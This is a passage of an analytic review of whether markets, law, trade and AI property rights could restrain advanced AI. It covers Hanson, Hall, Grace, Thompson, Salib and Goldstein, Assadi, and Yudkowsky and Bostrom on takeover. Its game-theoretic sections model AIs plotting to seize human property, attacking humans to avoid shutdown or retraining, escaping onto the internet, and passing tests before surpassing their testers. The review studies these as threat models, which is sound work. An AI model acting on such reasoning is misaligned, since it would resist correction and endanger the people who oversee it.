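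In Hanson's example, a taxi firm uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that runs the whole firm and ignores its investors is harder to remove, and it could do substantial damage before they cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals also stage coups, and most of the loss falls on whoever owned or governed the organisation. Where bystanders are at risk, as with cars and aircraft, Hanson would rely on liability insurance. No insurer could pay for a harm as large as Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear, so the insurance argument works only if each venture stays small.

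Leaders of organisations already divert some of what they manage to themselves. Economists call these gains rents, and in *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson uses their size as a rough measure of how badly owners control their organisations. Human owners might control AI managers less well, because the AIs would be faster, more competent and culturally more distant, but Hanson thinks rents two or four times as high would be tolerable. If managers now kept 5% of a firm's income, quadrupling that share would still leave the owners with 80%. He also thinks some ventures would suffer coups, but that humans as a whole would do fine if each venture was a small part of the world economy.

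Hanson expects that at some time in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it will double every few months or faster instead of every 15 years. He thinks ten years is plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal AIs that don't do what their owners want. His forecast extrapolates from only three earlier transitions: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He adds that large parts of the world grew together in each of them, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. The first transition is less reassuring on this point, since no other human species survives. Hanson was also reassured that the chatbots of 2023 were not agents with plans of their own, but developers have since built agents.

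Even a ten-year transition would lead to a world that changes too fast for human courts to keep up. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold during a two-year lawsuit. AIs would have to do most of the work of the legal system, so the decade would be useful mainly for bringing them into that system while people can still check their work.

### Why a self-improving AI might prefer to trade

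Competition would no longer protect anyone if a single AI could improve itself faster than everyone else combined. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, argued at a 2008 conference that such an AI would do better to get a job. He summarizes the argument in *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009).

Hall estimates that about 30,000 people in the United States work in fields related to cognitive science, and assumes that together they improve AI as fast as Moore's law improves hardware. This implies an annual improvement of 60% for the whole group, or 0.002% per person. A single human-level AI that spent all its time improving itself would therefore improve by 0.002% a year. If it worked as an accountant instead and spent its salary on new hardware, it would benefit from everyone else's progress.

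By the same reasoning, an AI that is good at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy software from whoever is best at writing it. It may become better at making chips, but so will Intel, which can hire AIs too. The point at which the AI could do everything for itself therefore keeps moving further away. Hall notes that the conclusion holds even if his figures are far off. If 300 researchers could do the work of the 30,000, an AI that put all its resources into improving itself would still improve by only 0.2% a year.

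To find an upper limit on growth, Hall imagines that the 30,000 researchers resign in favour of 30,000 AIs and spend their salaries on renting computers for them. Hardware becomes cheaper and software improves at the same rate. After ten years the AIs do the work of about five billion people. Hall calls this growth of roughly 300% a year, though his figures imply a 3.3-fold annual increase, or 230%. He doubted that real growth would reach this limit, because the slowest component would hold back the rest. By one measure, growth has already exceeded it. Epoch AI's figure for the world's capacity to run AI agents is a 4.6-fold rise in a year, partly because companies have also spent far more on hardware, while Hall kept the budget fixed.

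The argument is convincing for one AI that can do the work of one researcher. But with a hardware overhang, one developer could run millions of copies of the first human-level AI from the start. A developer with seven million AI researchers would gain little by buying improvements from a field of 30,000 people. Hall accepts that an AI should stop trading once it can match the market's progress alone. He expects the market to stay ahead because AI labour will become cheap for everyone, but that requires rivals to have AI of similar quality. So Hall shows that trade is the better strategy on the assumption that ability will be widely spread.

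He also compares trading only with working alone, and says little about theft except that an AI running on stolen computers probably couldn't put more than a tenth of its resources into research. The argument also doesn't make humans permanent trading partners. In the 2008 conference paper, as prhodes summarises it in the wiki entry *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, Hall expects the first AIs to be few and to buy from people what they can't make themselves. As they multiply and learn, they will probably come to trade only with one another, and humans would then need the retirement income Hanson describes.

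### Kurzweil's market test

Hanson wants institutions that work even if AIs have strange values, while Ray Kurzweil expects an open market to give AIs human values. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that the best environment for AI is a free market in which customers have to accept each small advance. He expects many separate projects to contribute to AI, and people to build it into their infrastructure and eventually their own bodies and brains. AI will reflect human values, he writes, "because it will be us". He thinks secret government programmes would be more dangerous because they would drive other development underground.

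Kurzweil's model is the computer virus. People once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed a defence against each new kind, and the damage has stayed small compared with the benefits of networks. Nobody designed the whole system of defences in advance. Kurzweil warns that the contest will never end and that the stakes will rise.

Market acceptance is a real but narrow test. Customers reject a product that annoys them or fails at its task, but they may still buy one that harms other people. The claim that AI "will be us" depends on AI merging with human brains, whereas the systems of 2026 run in data centres owned by a few companies.

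Kurzweil admits that his proposal to encourage tolerance and liberty in society is vague and "certainly not foolproof". He says there is no absolute protection against advanced AI, and he believes a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. If so, AIs of similar ability would have to help enforce the law, as Sotala and Yampolskiy argued.

### Law without goodwill

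Grace at first doubted that AIs would enforce a law that protects people they have no use for. A powerful AI seems to have good reason to rob someone whenever their property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever they might produce with it. That could be true of almost everyone once machines can use the same resources far better. Grace partly changed her mind because this calculation involves one AI and one person, while law involves many agents.

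Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The resulting conflict harms everyone, but whoever is strongest at the moment gains from continuing it. In Grace's account, law ends this because the members of a very large group commit in advance to defend the victim in any smaller conflict, so a strong agent that attacks a weak one faces a group stronger than itself.

Suppose four AIs have 30, 25, 20 and 15 units of power and humans have 10, for a total of 100. Assume for simplicity that the stronger side always wins and takes everything the other side owns. In the table below, "law" means that everyone outside the attacking coalition defends the victim.

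| Distribution of power | Attackers | Defenders | Can they seize human property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs 30, 25, 20, 15; humans 10; no law | Strongest AI: 30 | Humans: 10 | Yes |
| The same, with law | Strongest AI: 30 | Everyone else: 70 | No |
| The same, with law | Two strongest AIs: 55 | Everyone else: 45 | Yes |
| AIs 55, 15, 12, 8; humans 10; with law | Strongest AI: 55 | Everyone else: 45 | Yes |
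| 100 AIs with 0.9 each; humans 10; with law | 55 AIs: 49.5 | Everyone else: 50.5 | No |
| The same, but every AI expects the others to turn on humans | 100 AIs: 90 | Humans: 10 | Yes |

In the third case, the two strongest AIs can win if they act together, but the strongest has to propose the plan first. If the other reports it, the would-be thief faces 70. Hearing the plan and not reporting it is also risky if the group punishes silence. The danger of exposure rises with the number of agents a plot needs. With 100 equal AIs, a winning plot needs 56 members. If each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting the plan, a plotter who needs one partner avoids exposure 95% of the time, and one who needs 55 avoids it about 6% of the time.

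Success also endangers the winners. Suppose the two strongest AIs split the humans' 10 equally, so that they have 35 and 30. Everyone has just seen that a majority can plunder a minority. The AI with 35 can then join the one with 20 and attack the one with 30, with a majority of 55 to 45. If p is the chance that the second-strongest AI later loses everything this way, joining the first plot leaves it with 30(1 − p) on average, whereas keeping the peace leaves it with 25. It gains by joining only if p is less than one in six.

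The humans' own strength hardly matters in this account. If they held 1% of the power and 100 equal AIs shared the other 99%, a plot would still need more than half of the total. Hanson's claim about the later period requires this.

Grace also asked how much of today's order comes from traits that AIs might lack. Many people would refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they were certain to get away with it, and most people conform. The behaviour of sociopaths is weak evidence, because they live among people with more empathy. A better test is how societies treat groups that the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities. Grace believed that societies usually treat these groups much better than they would without law, but she had not studied the matter closely, and she noted how easily a majority can steal under the guise of justice. She expected that less empathetic agents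 would find it somewhat easier to organise a seizure, but not enough to make a large difference.

### Where Grace's account stops working

An agent stronger than all the others combined can ignore the law, as in the fourth row of the table. A few very strong agents are nearly as dangerous, since each has to recruit only one or two others to do the same. Grace thought that very powerful AIs would not weaken the law if there were enough of them, because organising a majority of them would be as hard as organising a majority of people is now.

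Grace worried more about an obvious line between humans and AIs. Each potential thief has to guess which side the others will take, and with an obvious line they can all make the same guess without any recruiting. The precedent is also less frightening if no similar line divides the AIs, because each can treat the robbery of humans as a special case. In the example, a fall in p from one in four to one in fifty would raise the second-strongest AI's average from 22.5 to 29.4, above the 25 it has under law. Grace therefore hoped for a wide range of AIs and human-machine combinations, with many small trades and friendships across any boundary. She thought separate laws for humans and AIs would be a terrible idea. Hanson similarly recommended in 2010 that humans and AIs live intermingled, under the same institutions.

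Henry Thompson, an economist, argues that humans might keep something even if one AI became stronger than everyone else. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they own. If governments can punish theft at a lower cost than the harm it does, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI limits what it takes. If they have nowhere to go, it may tax them indefinitely, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. The condition for taxing is

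δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, T is its yearly income from taxing and δ is the value it places today on one unit of income next year. Let S be 100, s be 10 and T be 40. Then the AI prefers to tax if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI that could live indefinitely to be patient enough.

In the bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to deal with people. They can produce just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. Thompson concludes that complete confiscation can happen only if punishment, escape and patience all fail at once.

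Thompson's model assumes that human work stays useful, since even an AI that is better at everything may have more valuable uses for its own computing power. If the AI could instead replace people with machines and get 50 a year after taking everything, it would gain more from confiscation in every year, and no amount of patience would make taxing worthwhile. Even useful work does not guarantee a living. Hanson himself points out that after cars arrived, most horses could not earn enough to cover their own subsistence. And if Thompson is right, a single dominant AI would tax people on its own terms, which is far from the legal protection Hanson has in mind.

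### How speed affects these conditions

Hanson's and Grace's arguments both depend on power staying dispersed and on relationships between humans and AIs being too mixed for an obvious split. A gradual transition makes both conditions more likely, but neither argument depends on the transition lasting a particular number of years.

Dispersion depends on how a lead compares with the pace of progress. Suppose all developers follow the same path and the power of their AI doubles every D months. A developer who is L months ahead is then 2^(L/D) times as strong as each of its rivals. With n equal rivals, it outweighs all of them combined once

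2^(L/D) > n.

A developer with a six-month lead over four equal rivals is 1.4 times as strong as each of them if power doubles yearly, which is far from dominance. If power doubles every three months, the developer is four times as strong as each rival and equal to all four combined. If power doubles monthly, it is 64 times as strong as each and 16 times as strong as all four combined. Markets and law can easily constrain a developer with a six-month lead in a gradual transition, but in a sudden one the same lead can make it too powerful for them to constrain. This calculation exaggerates the danger at first, because armies, factories and money also count as power and don't double whenever software improves.

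Working relationships between people and AIs take time to develop. Over ten years, people and AIs can work in the same firms, sign and renew contracts, and learn which systems keep their promises. Older and newer AIs, with many different owners, would fill much of the gap between human and superhuman ability. Courts and police could adopt AI assistants while they were still able to check the assistants' work against their own. If the transition took only a few weeks, a handful of systems would be far more capable than everyone else and would have no established relationships to lose.

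But slow progress guarantees neither condition. Even if power doubled only once a year, a developer with a three-year lead would be eight times as strong as each rival and stronger than four of them combined. If power doubled monthly but the nearest rivals were only two weeks behind, the leader would be just 1.4 times as strong as each. Relationships could also stay separate through a long transition if AIs could not legally make binding agreements in their own right, or if they learned to coordinate with one another and leave humans out. And if every business ran copies of the same two models, and all copies of a model shared its goals, there would be millions of AIs but only two agents in Grace's sense, so one would have to recruit only the other to form a plot.

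## The case that AI systems must hold rights before law can bind them

Hanson expects AIs to uphold the law because they will rely on it themselves. They couldn't do so at present, because an AI system can't own anything, make a binding contract or sue, and its owner may copy, retrain or delete it at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that these rules would drive people and capable AI systems into conflict. They want to give such systems some of the rights that corporations have.

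Salib and Goldstein conclude that AIs need something to lose before punishment can deter them from breaking legal duties. A company that finds its AI pursuing goals of its own will probably switch it off or retrain it even if it has broken no law, because a system that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. An AI that can foresee this has little more to fear from a court, which could order nothing worse.

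### Present law as a prisoner's dilemma

The argument concerns misaligned AIs that can anticipate what people will do and have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control them but could still defeat them in a war. Filan asked Salib about these limits in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Salib replied that nobody feared GPT-4 would destroy humanity to avoid retirement, and that an AI able to win with almost no loss to itself would have no reason to compromise.

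Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. An attack is any attempt to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or changing its goals. The alternative is to ignore the other side and pursue one's own projects. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
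| AIs ignore | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same holds for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both ignored the other.

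The dispute may begin with a single company, but police, courts and perhaps the army would side with the owner. The AI would have to expect resistance from all of them, and a limited attack would leave them able to strike back.

The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one. If the victim could retaliate strongly enough to push the attacker's payoff below 3,000, mutual peace would be stable even under present law. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their matrix is therefore better read as a plausible bad case than as a forecast.

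### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

If the law forbade people to delete a capable AI or change its goals without its consent, its owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer from humans to AIs when humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. Without the right, the AIs get nothing in that case and humans get 5,000. With a transfer of 1,500, the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Obeying then gives the AIs more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and exploiting them still gives humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone.

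This peace is fragile. Let U be the payoff from attacking a side that doesn't fight back, and t the size of the transfer. The AIs obey only if t is more than 1,000. Humans prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them only if U − t is more than 3,000, and if humans ignored the AIs, the AIs would do best by attacking. Both conditions can hold only if U is above 4,000. With U at 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can secure peace.

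The AIs would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Everything the right gives them comes at human expense, so humans would gain by withdrawing it later. If AIs were getting stronger every year, humans might also want to attack while they could still win. AIs that expected the right to lapse would face the same incentives as in the first game.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary bargains instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals.

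Without enforceable contracts, even a small sale is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides perform, each gets 3. If the buyer takes the goods without paying, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. If neither performs, each gets 1. With a contract, the cheated seller can sue, which leaves each side with 2 after damages and legal costs. The buyer now gets less by cheating than by performing, so both sides keep the bargain.

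A gain of 3 is tiny next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After n trades each side has 3n, and

3n > 5,000 once n reaches 1,667.

If both sides expect at least that many trades, each does better by trading than by attacking. Trade also creates wealth. Two sides that ignore each other have 6,000 between them, while 1,667 trades produce just over 10,000.

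AIs would need property rights as well as the right to make contracts, or their owners could take whatever the AIs earned. They would also need the right to sue for injuries, or anyone could threaten to destroy an AI that refused a bad offer. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because each of these could upset the balance of power. They make no firm recommendation about political rights.

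Filan asked whether reputation could do the same job, since few people sue over a small purchase. Salib agreed that reputation does a lot, but said it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. It also depends on law in the background. An AI with an excellent reputation still couldn't build up savings if its owner were free to empty its account.

### How stable is the peace?

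Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994; otherwise, no number of trades would be enough. The AI can therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year if it trades daily, but by no more than 0.06% if it trades once a year.

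The formula also covers the risk that trade will end. If an AI trades daily and sees more than a 0.06% chance each day that humans will shut it down or have nothing left to sell, it does better by attacking.

Past trade protects against attack less than the calculation suggests. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it had earned before. If it could keep its earlier gains, only future trade would restrain it, and only if it always expected another 1,667 trades. If both sides knew when the last trade would happen, each would attack on that day, and each would therefore want to attack the day before. Salib and Goldstein accept that the series of trades must have no fixed end.

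Mutual attack also remains stable even when trade is worth more, since neither side wants to be the only one keeping the peace. Let V be the total value of future trade and q the chance that the other side attacks at the start. Trading is better if

(1 − q)V > 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q).

At 1,667 trades, the minimum, V is 5,001 and peace holds only if each side thinks an attack by the other is less than 0.1% likely. That limit rises to 50% at 2,000 trades and 83% at 3,334.

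For this reason Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. When people give rights to AIs they could still exploit freely, they give something up, which is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. Salib and Goldstein also cite two studies of trade between people. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither study involved a group that might soon have no use for the other.

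### What humans would have to sell

AIs could buy land or computers from people, but that trade would end once they owned everything they wanted. Peace would last only if they still wanted human labour.

Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, argue that AI systems might still trade with people even if they were better than people at every task. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost $500 in lost fees.

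Unlike Alice, AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips or electricity than of time. If chips are scarce, an AI gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use AI chips. If energy is scarce, people compete with AIs for it, and an AI that can do their work more efficiently does better to seize the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion power. Even so, peace would depend on which input was scarce, and granting AIs rights cannot determine that.

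### Assadi's argument from precedent

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi also wants AIs to earn wages and own things, but does not assume that they will have any use for human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In the future Assadi describes, people may do no useful work and live entirely on what they own, much like Hanson's retirees. These people are safe because other owners fear the precedent that robbing them would set.

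Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because robbing Alaskans would make every other owner wonder who was next. People would also work and invest less, leaving the robbers with less to buy. Grace's account of law has bystanders defending the victim, but in Assadi's account robbery can be a mistake even without that defense.

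In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objected that Alaskans work and are much like other Americans, whereas AIs could rob only those who produce nothing and spare everyone useful. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too. If medium and strong AIs robbed humans for being useless, weak AIs could see that their own savings would be at risk once better models replaced them. Even AIs that never expect to become obsolete may employ or trade with some that do, and those might refuse to work for the same wages.

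How strongly the precedent deters depends on how much humans own. Let h be the human share of all wealth, and suppose that AIs divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the robbery adds a chance d that an AI will later lose everything, it gains on average when

(1 − d)/(1 − h) > 1, which means d < h.

An added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter the AIs if humans own 1% of the world's wealth, but the added risk must be above 50% if humans own half. Leaving aside the damage to production, humans are therefore in most danger while they still own a large share of the wealth. Assadi's proposal helps because wages would gradually make AIs owners too.

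Grace saw the line between humans and AIs as the main danger to her account, and rights might also blur that line. Assadi expects AIs without rights to have an obvious reason to unite. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

### Three historical cases

War Communism, the policy of Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921, is meant to show that an economy collapses without secure property. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. According to figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. A civil war was also under way, so the policy can't account for all of the decline. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing things. The case is therefore good evidence that workers and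 managers need secure property, but much weaker evidence that an economy would suffer if only idle shareholders lost theirs.

Assadi uses the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s to argue that total expropriation can be a mistake even for the stronger side. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth as much land, and to give up the rest. The Cherokees adopted these methods, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. In Assadi's view, this made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened the wars that followed.

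But the United States took the Cherokee land anyway and kept it. Filan worried that robbery could spread once one AI started it, even if each AI had only a 0.5% chance of being the first. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%. Assadi answered that AIs might police one another, as the federal government should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Such policing works against a rogue minority, but not when the government itself breaks the treaty, as Jackson's did. Assadi also accepts that Jefferson's plan, a partly coerced sale, was economically rational though not necessarily just. By the same logic, AIs might find it rational to leave people a tenth of what they have.

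Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to explain as a mistake. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. Europeans arrived around 1800 and found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and European seal hunters are still alive today. Assadi concludes that total expropriation is most likely when the gap in power is enormous and the two sides have never shared a legal system. Amazon is far more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but both have always operated under the same property law, and the seller is safe.

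### Why build an AI that can demand wages?

If AIs could keep what they earned, companies would have much less reason to build them. Filan suggested to Salib that AI rights might amount to a hidden proposal to pause AI development. Assadi first answers that a company could train its AI to hand over its wages willingly. If nobody knew how to do that reliably, companies would stop building such systems, so the proposal would act as a pause only when alignment was hard.

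Filan replied that a company able to make its AI give away its income could probably make it do anything else, in which case property rights would hardly matter. Assadi expects the first such AIs to be easy to align but their successors to drift from human values over many generations, at which point property rights would become the main protection.

As a compromise, Assadi suggests letting the developer keep a fixed share of the AI's earnings. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train and earns $4 billion over its life after paying for its own computing time. With a 10% share, the developer gets $400 million, a loss of $600 million. It would need a 25% share to break even. A larger share makes the investment safer but leaves the AI with less to lose. Developers in countries that did not recognise AI rights could keep the full $4 billion, so a country acting alone might drive its developers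 abroad.

Assadi also argues that wages would give companies a stronger reason to solve alignment. An AI rebellion would harm everyone, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the harm, whereas an AI that kept its wages would cost its maker money directly. But this rewards companies for making AIs generous towards their makers, which is a narrower aim than making them safe for everyone else.

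### Counting AIs that can copy themselves

Courts would need to know who owns an account, who signed a contract and who must pay a fine. If an AI can run as a million copies, it could keep its money with one copy and commit an offence through another that owns nothing. Denying AIs the right to copy themselves would help only if officials could detect unauthorised copies.

Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to count AIs, but they suggest treating copies with identical goals as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. This suits their model, which has only one AI player. It is much worse for Assadi's argument, because an AI that owns nearly everything has no reason to fear that its property will be taken next.

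Filan pressed Assadi on a less extreme case, in which AIs that will never be obsolete do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. The stronger group could destroy the weaker one and run copies of itself on the captured machines. Human conquerors cannot do this, so conquest is more tempting for AIs. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the machines. The economy might also always need small, cheap models for simple work, and the stronger AIs would then have to build replacements. Neither reply helps if the weaker AIs are poorly defended and easy to replace.

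### Would rights strengthen a hostile AI?

An AI with a bank account can buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make a moderately powerful AI strong enough to ignore humans. They still think rights reduce danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack at once. They argue that at worst rights would only delay the war, though they admit that humans would lose the delayed war and might have won if it had come earlier.

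The conclusion depends heavily on how likely that early attack is. Let c be the chance of war without rights, w the chance that humans win it, and g the chance that rights let an AI grow strong enough to attack and win. Assume for simplicity that rights prevent every other war. They then make people safer only if

g < c(1 − w).

If war is certain without rights and humans have an even chance of winning, rights help as long as g is below 50%. If the chance of war is only 10%, g must be below 5%.

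Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI which needs only money to become dangerous could get it without rights, by persuading people to help or by escaping onto the internet. But a legal income would be easier to get and would attract less suspicion. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to increase their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and they would have to keep records of how they used computing power. Penalties would reflect how far an offence helped the AI to escape control, even if the offence had not yet caused harm. Breaches of these duties would be hard to detect, as with any regulation of systems more capable than their inspectors.

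Salib and Goldstein also expect that people could revoke the rights if AIs did something alarming. That makes granting rights early less risky for humans, but it weakens the assurance the rights are supposed to give AIs, because an AI that behaved well could still lose its rights if another AI misbehaved.

### How speed affects both arguments

Assadi says that how useful AI property rights are depends on the speed of takeoff. If a single AI rapidly outgrew the rest of the economy, it would need no trading partners and no other agent could threaten its property. In a slower transition, AIs would for years be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. They would have to work within human firms and markets, and their savings would come to depend on the same courts as people's. In a sudden transition, people would still own nearly everything when AIs became able to take it, so fear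 of setting a precedent would deter AIs least.

Assadi thinks a very fast rise is unlikely. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad at roughly 5% to 10% with property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated group, that rises quickly. When Filan asked about one AI that pulled ahead slowly and twenty that rose quickly together, Assadi considered both cases worse than a slow rise of many AIs but better than a fast rise of one. These are personal guesses, but they show that Assadi expects property rights to help little in a sudden transition.

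Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if AIs remain moderately powerful for long enough. At one trade a day, 1,667 trades take more than four and a half years. AIs could trade much more often, but one that expected to become unbeatable within a few months could trade until then and attack afterwards. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. If AIs went from controllable to unbeatable in a few weeks, a legislature that waited for the first moderately powerful system would grant the rights too late.

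## The case that a sudden jump leaves no time for constraints

Hanson, Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein all expect AI systems to spend years dealing with people and one another before any of them becomes too strong to punish. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in 2008 that those years might never come. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts from that year and the transcript of a later debate between them.

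Yudkowsky claimed that if one AI suddenly outgrew everyone else, no market, court or social norm could restrain it. He also claimed that such a jump would probably happen. These claims need separate defences, and Hanson spent most of the debate attacking the second.

### What a sudden jump takes away

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that went, within weeks or hours, from unremarkable to producing technology that would take humans decades to develop. It might order custom proteins over the internet, receive them in 72 hours, and use them to start building its own molecular machines.

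Customers can restrain a supplier that needs their next order. During the jump the AI would still need electricity, computing time and deliveries, but it might need some of them only once, and afterwards it could make what it wanted. It might still gain from trade, as the lawyer does by hiring an accountant, but Yudkowsky pointed out that every trade takes time and effort. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would have to explain the job, wait for what would seem to it a very long time, and then check an unreliable answer. He compared people in such an economy to a country where nobody can invest or adopt new technology.

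In Katja Grace's account, law depends on the victim's defenders being stronger together than the attacker. After a large enough jump in AI capability, they would no longer be stronger than an attacking AI system, so by the time a court or legislature acted, no police force could enforce its decision.

Rules in force before the jump are an exception, because an inspector with the power to halt a training run can do so while the AI is still weak, however fast it would have improved later. The conditional claim therefore covers constraints on an AI that has already jumped, and does not settle whether constraints could work on the company about to build one.

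Reputation fails as a constraint because good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence about a strong one. Hanson asked why developers couldn't test their AIs as they passed through near-human levels, slowing down as needed. Yudkowsky replied that tests can't guarantee an AI's values, because an AI under test faces different conditions from one that has surpassed its testers.

He also put the AI's choice in numbers. For an AI that doesn't share human values and has just gained an overwhelming lead, sharing technology and trading is worth 10 units, and taking over is worth 1,000. The risk of failure would hardly deter such an AI. If a failed takeover left it with nothing, it would still gain on average by trying whenever

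1,000p > 10,

where p is its chance of success, so any chance above 1% is enough. Yudkowsky chose the payoffs only as an illustration, and an AI with more to lose would want better odds. But a sudden jump changes both sides of the calculation, because it makes the prize larger and leaves nobody able to impose the penalty. The AI's conduct would then depend on its goals alone, which is why Yudkowsky thought its designers had to get them right beforehand.

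### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave this kind of dominance its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) quotes a definition under which an actor has this advantage if its technology and other resources are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor might still be too cautious or too ethical to use it.

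Bostrom argued that the faster the takeoff, the less likely two projects are to go through it at the same time. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the relevant chapter, a machine that became superintelligent months before the next one might have time to stop its rivals and establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

A lead of a few months matters more the faster the leader is growing. If ability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as able as its rival. If ability doubles every three months, the project is four times as able. If ability doubles every week, six months contain 26 doublings, and the project is 67 million times as able.

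Growth that fast would probably hit a limit within 26 weeks. A fairer calculation caps the increase, for example at a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings.

| Ability doubles every | Largest gap with no ceiling | Time to rise a thousandfold | Largest gap if growth stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 4 times | 2.5 years | 4 times |
| Week | 67 million times | 10 weeks | 1,000 times, for 16 weeks |

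In the weekly case, the leader reaches the ceiling in week 10 and the follower doesn't start to rise until week 26. For the 16 weeks in between, the leader is a thousand times as able as its nearest rival. If it uses that time to disable the rival, the gap never closes. At the slower speeds, the follower starts to rise long before the leader reaches the ceiling.

Greater ability might still not be enough to win a war. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview on nuclear deterrence, reports that nobody can test a first strike on the actual target and that some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. A strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's 1,000 warheads would leave 50. Cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons look more plausible, but an attacker couldn't rehearse them on the real target either. The risk of retaliation gives a government that could lose its cities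 a strong reason to hold back, but it would matter less to an AI that doesn't care about cities, though the AI would still need some computers and power stations to survive the war.

### Does progress stay inside one project?

Hanson doubted that one project could leave the rest of the economy behind, though he could imagine the whole economy speeding up enormously. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

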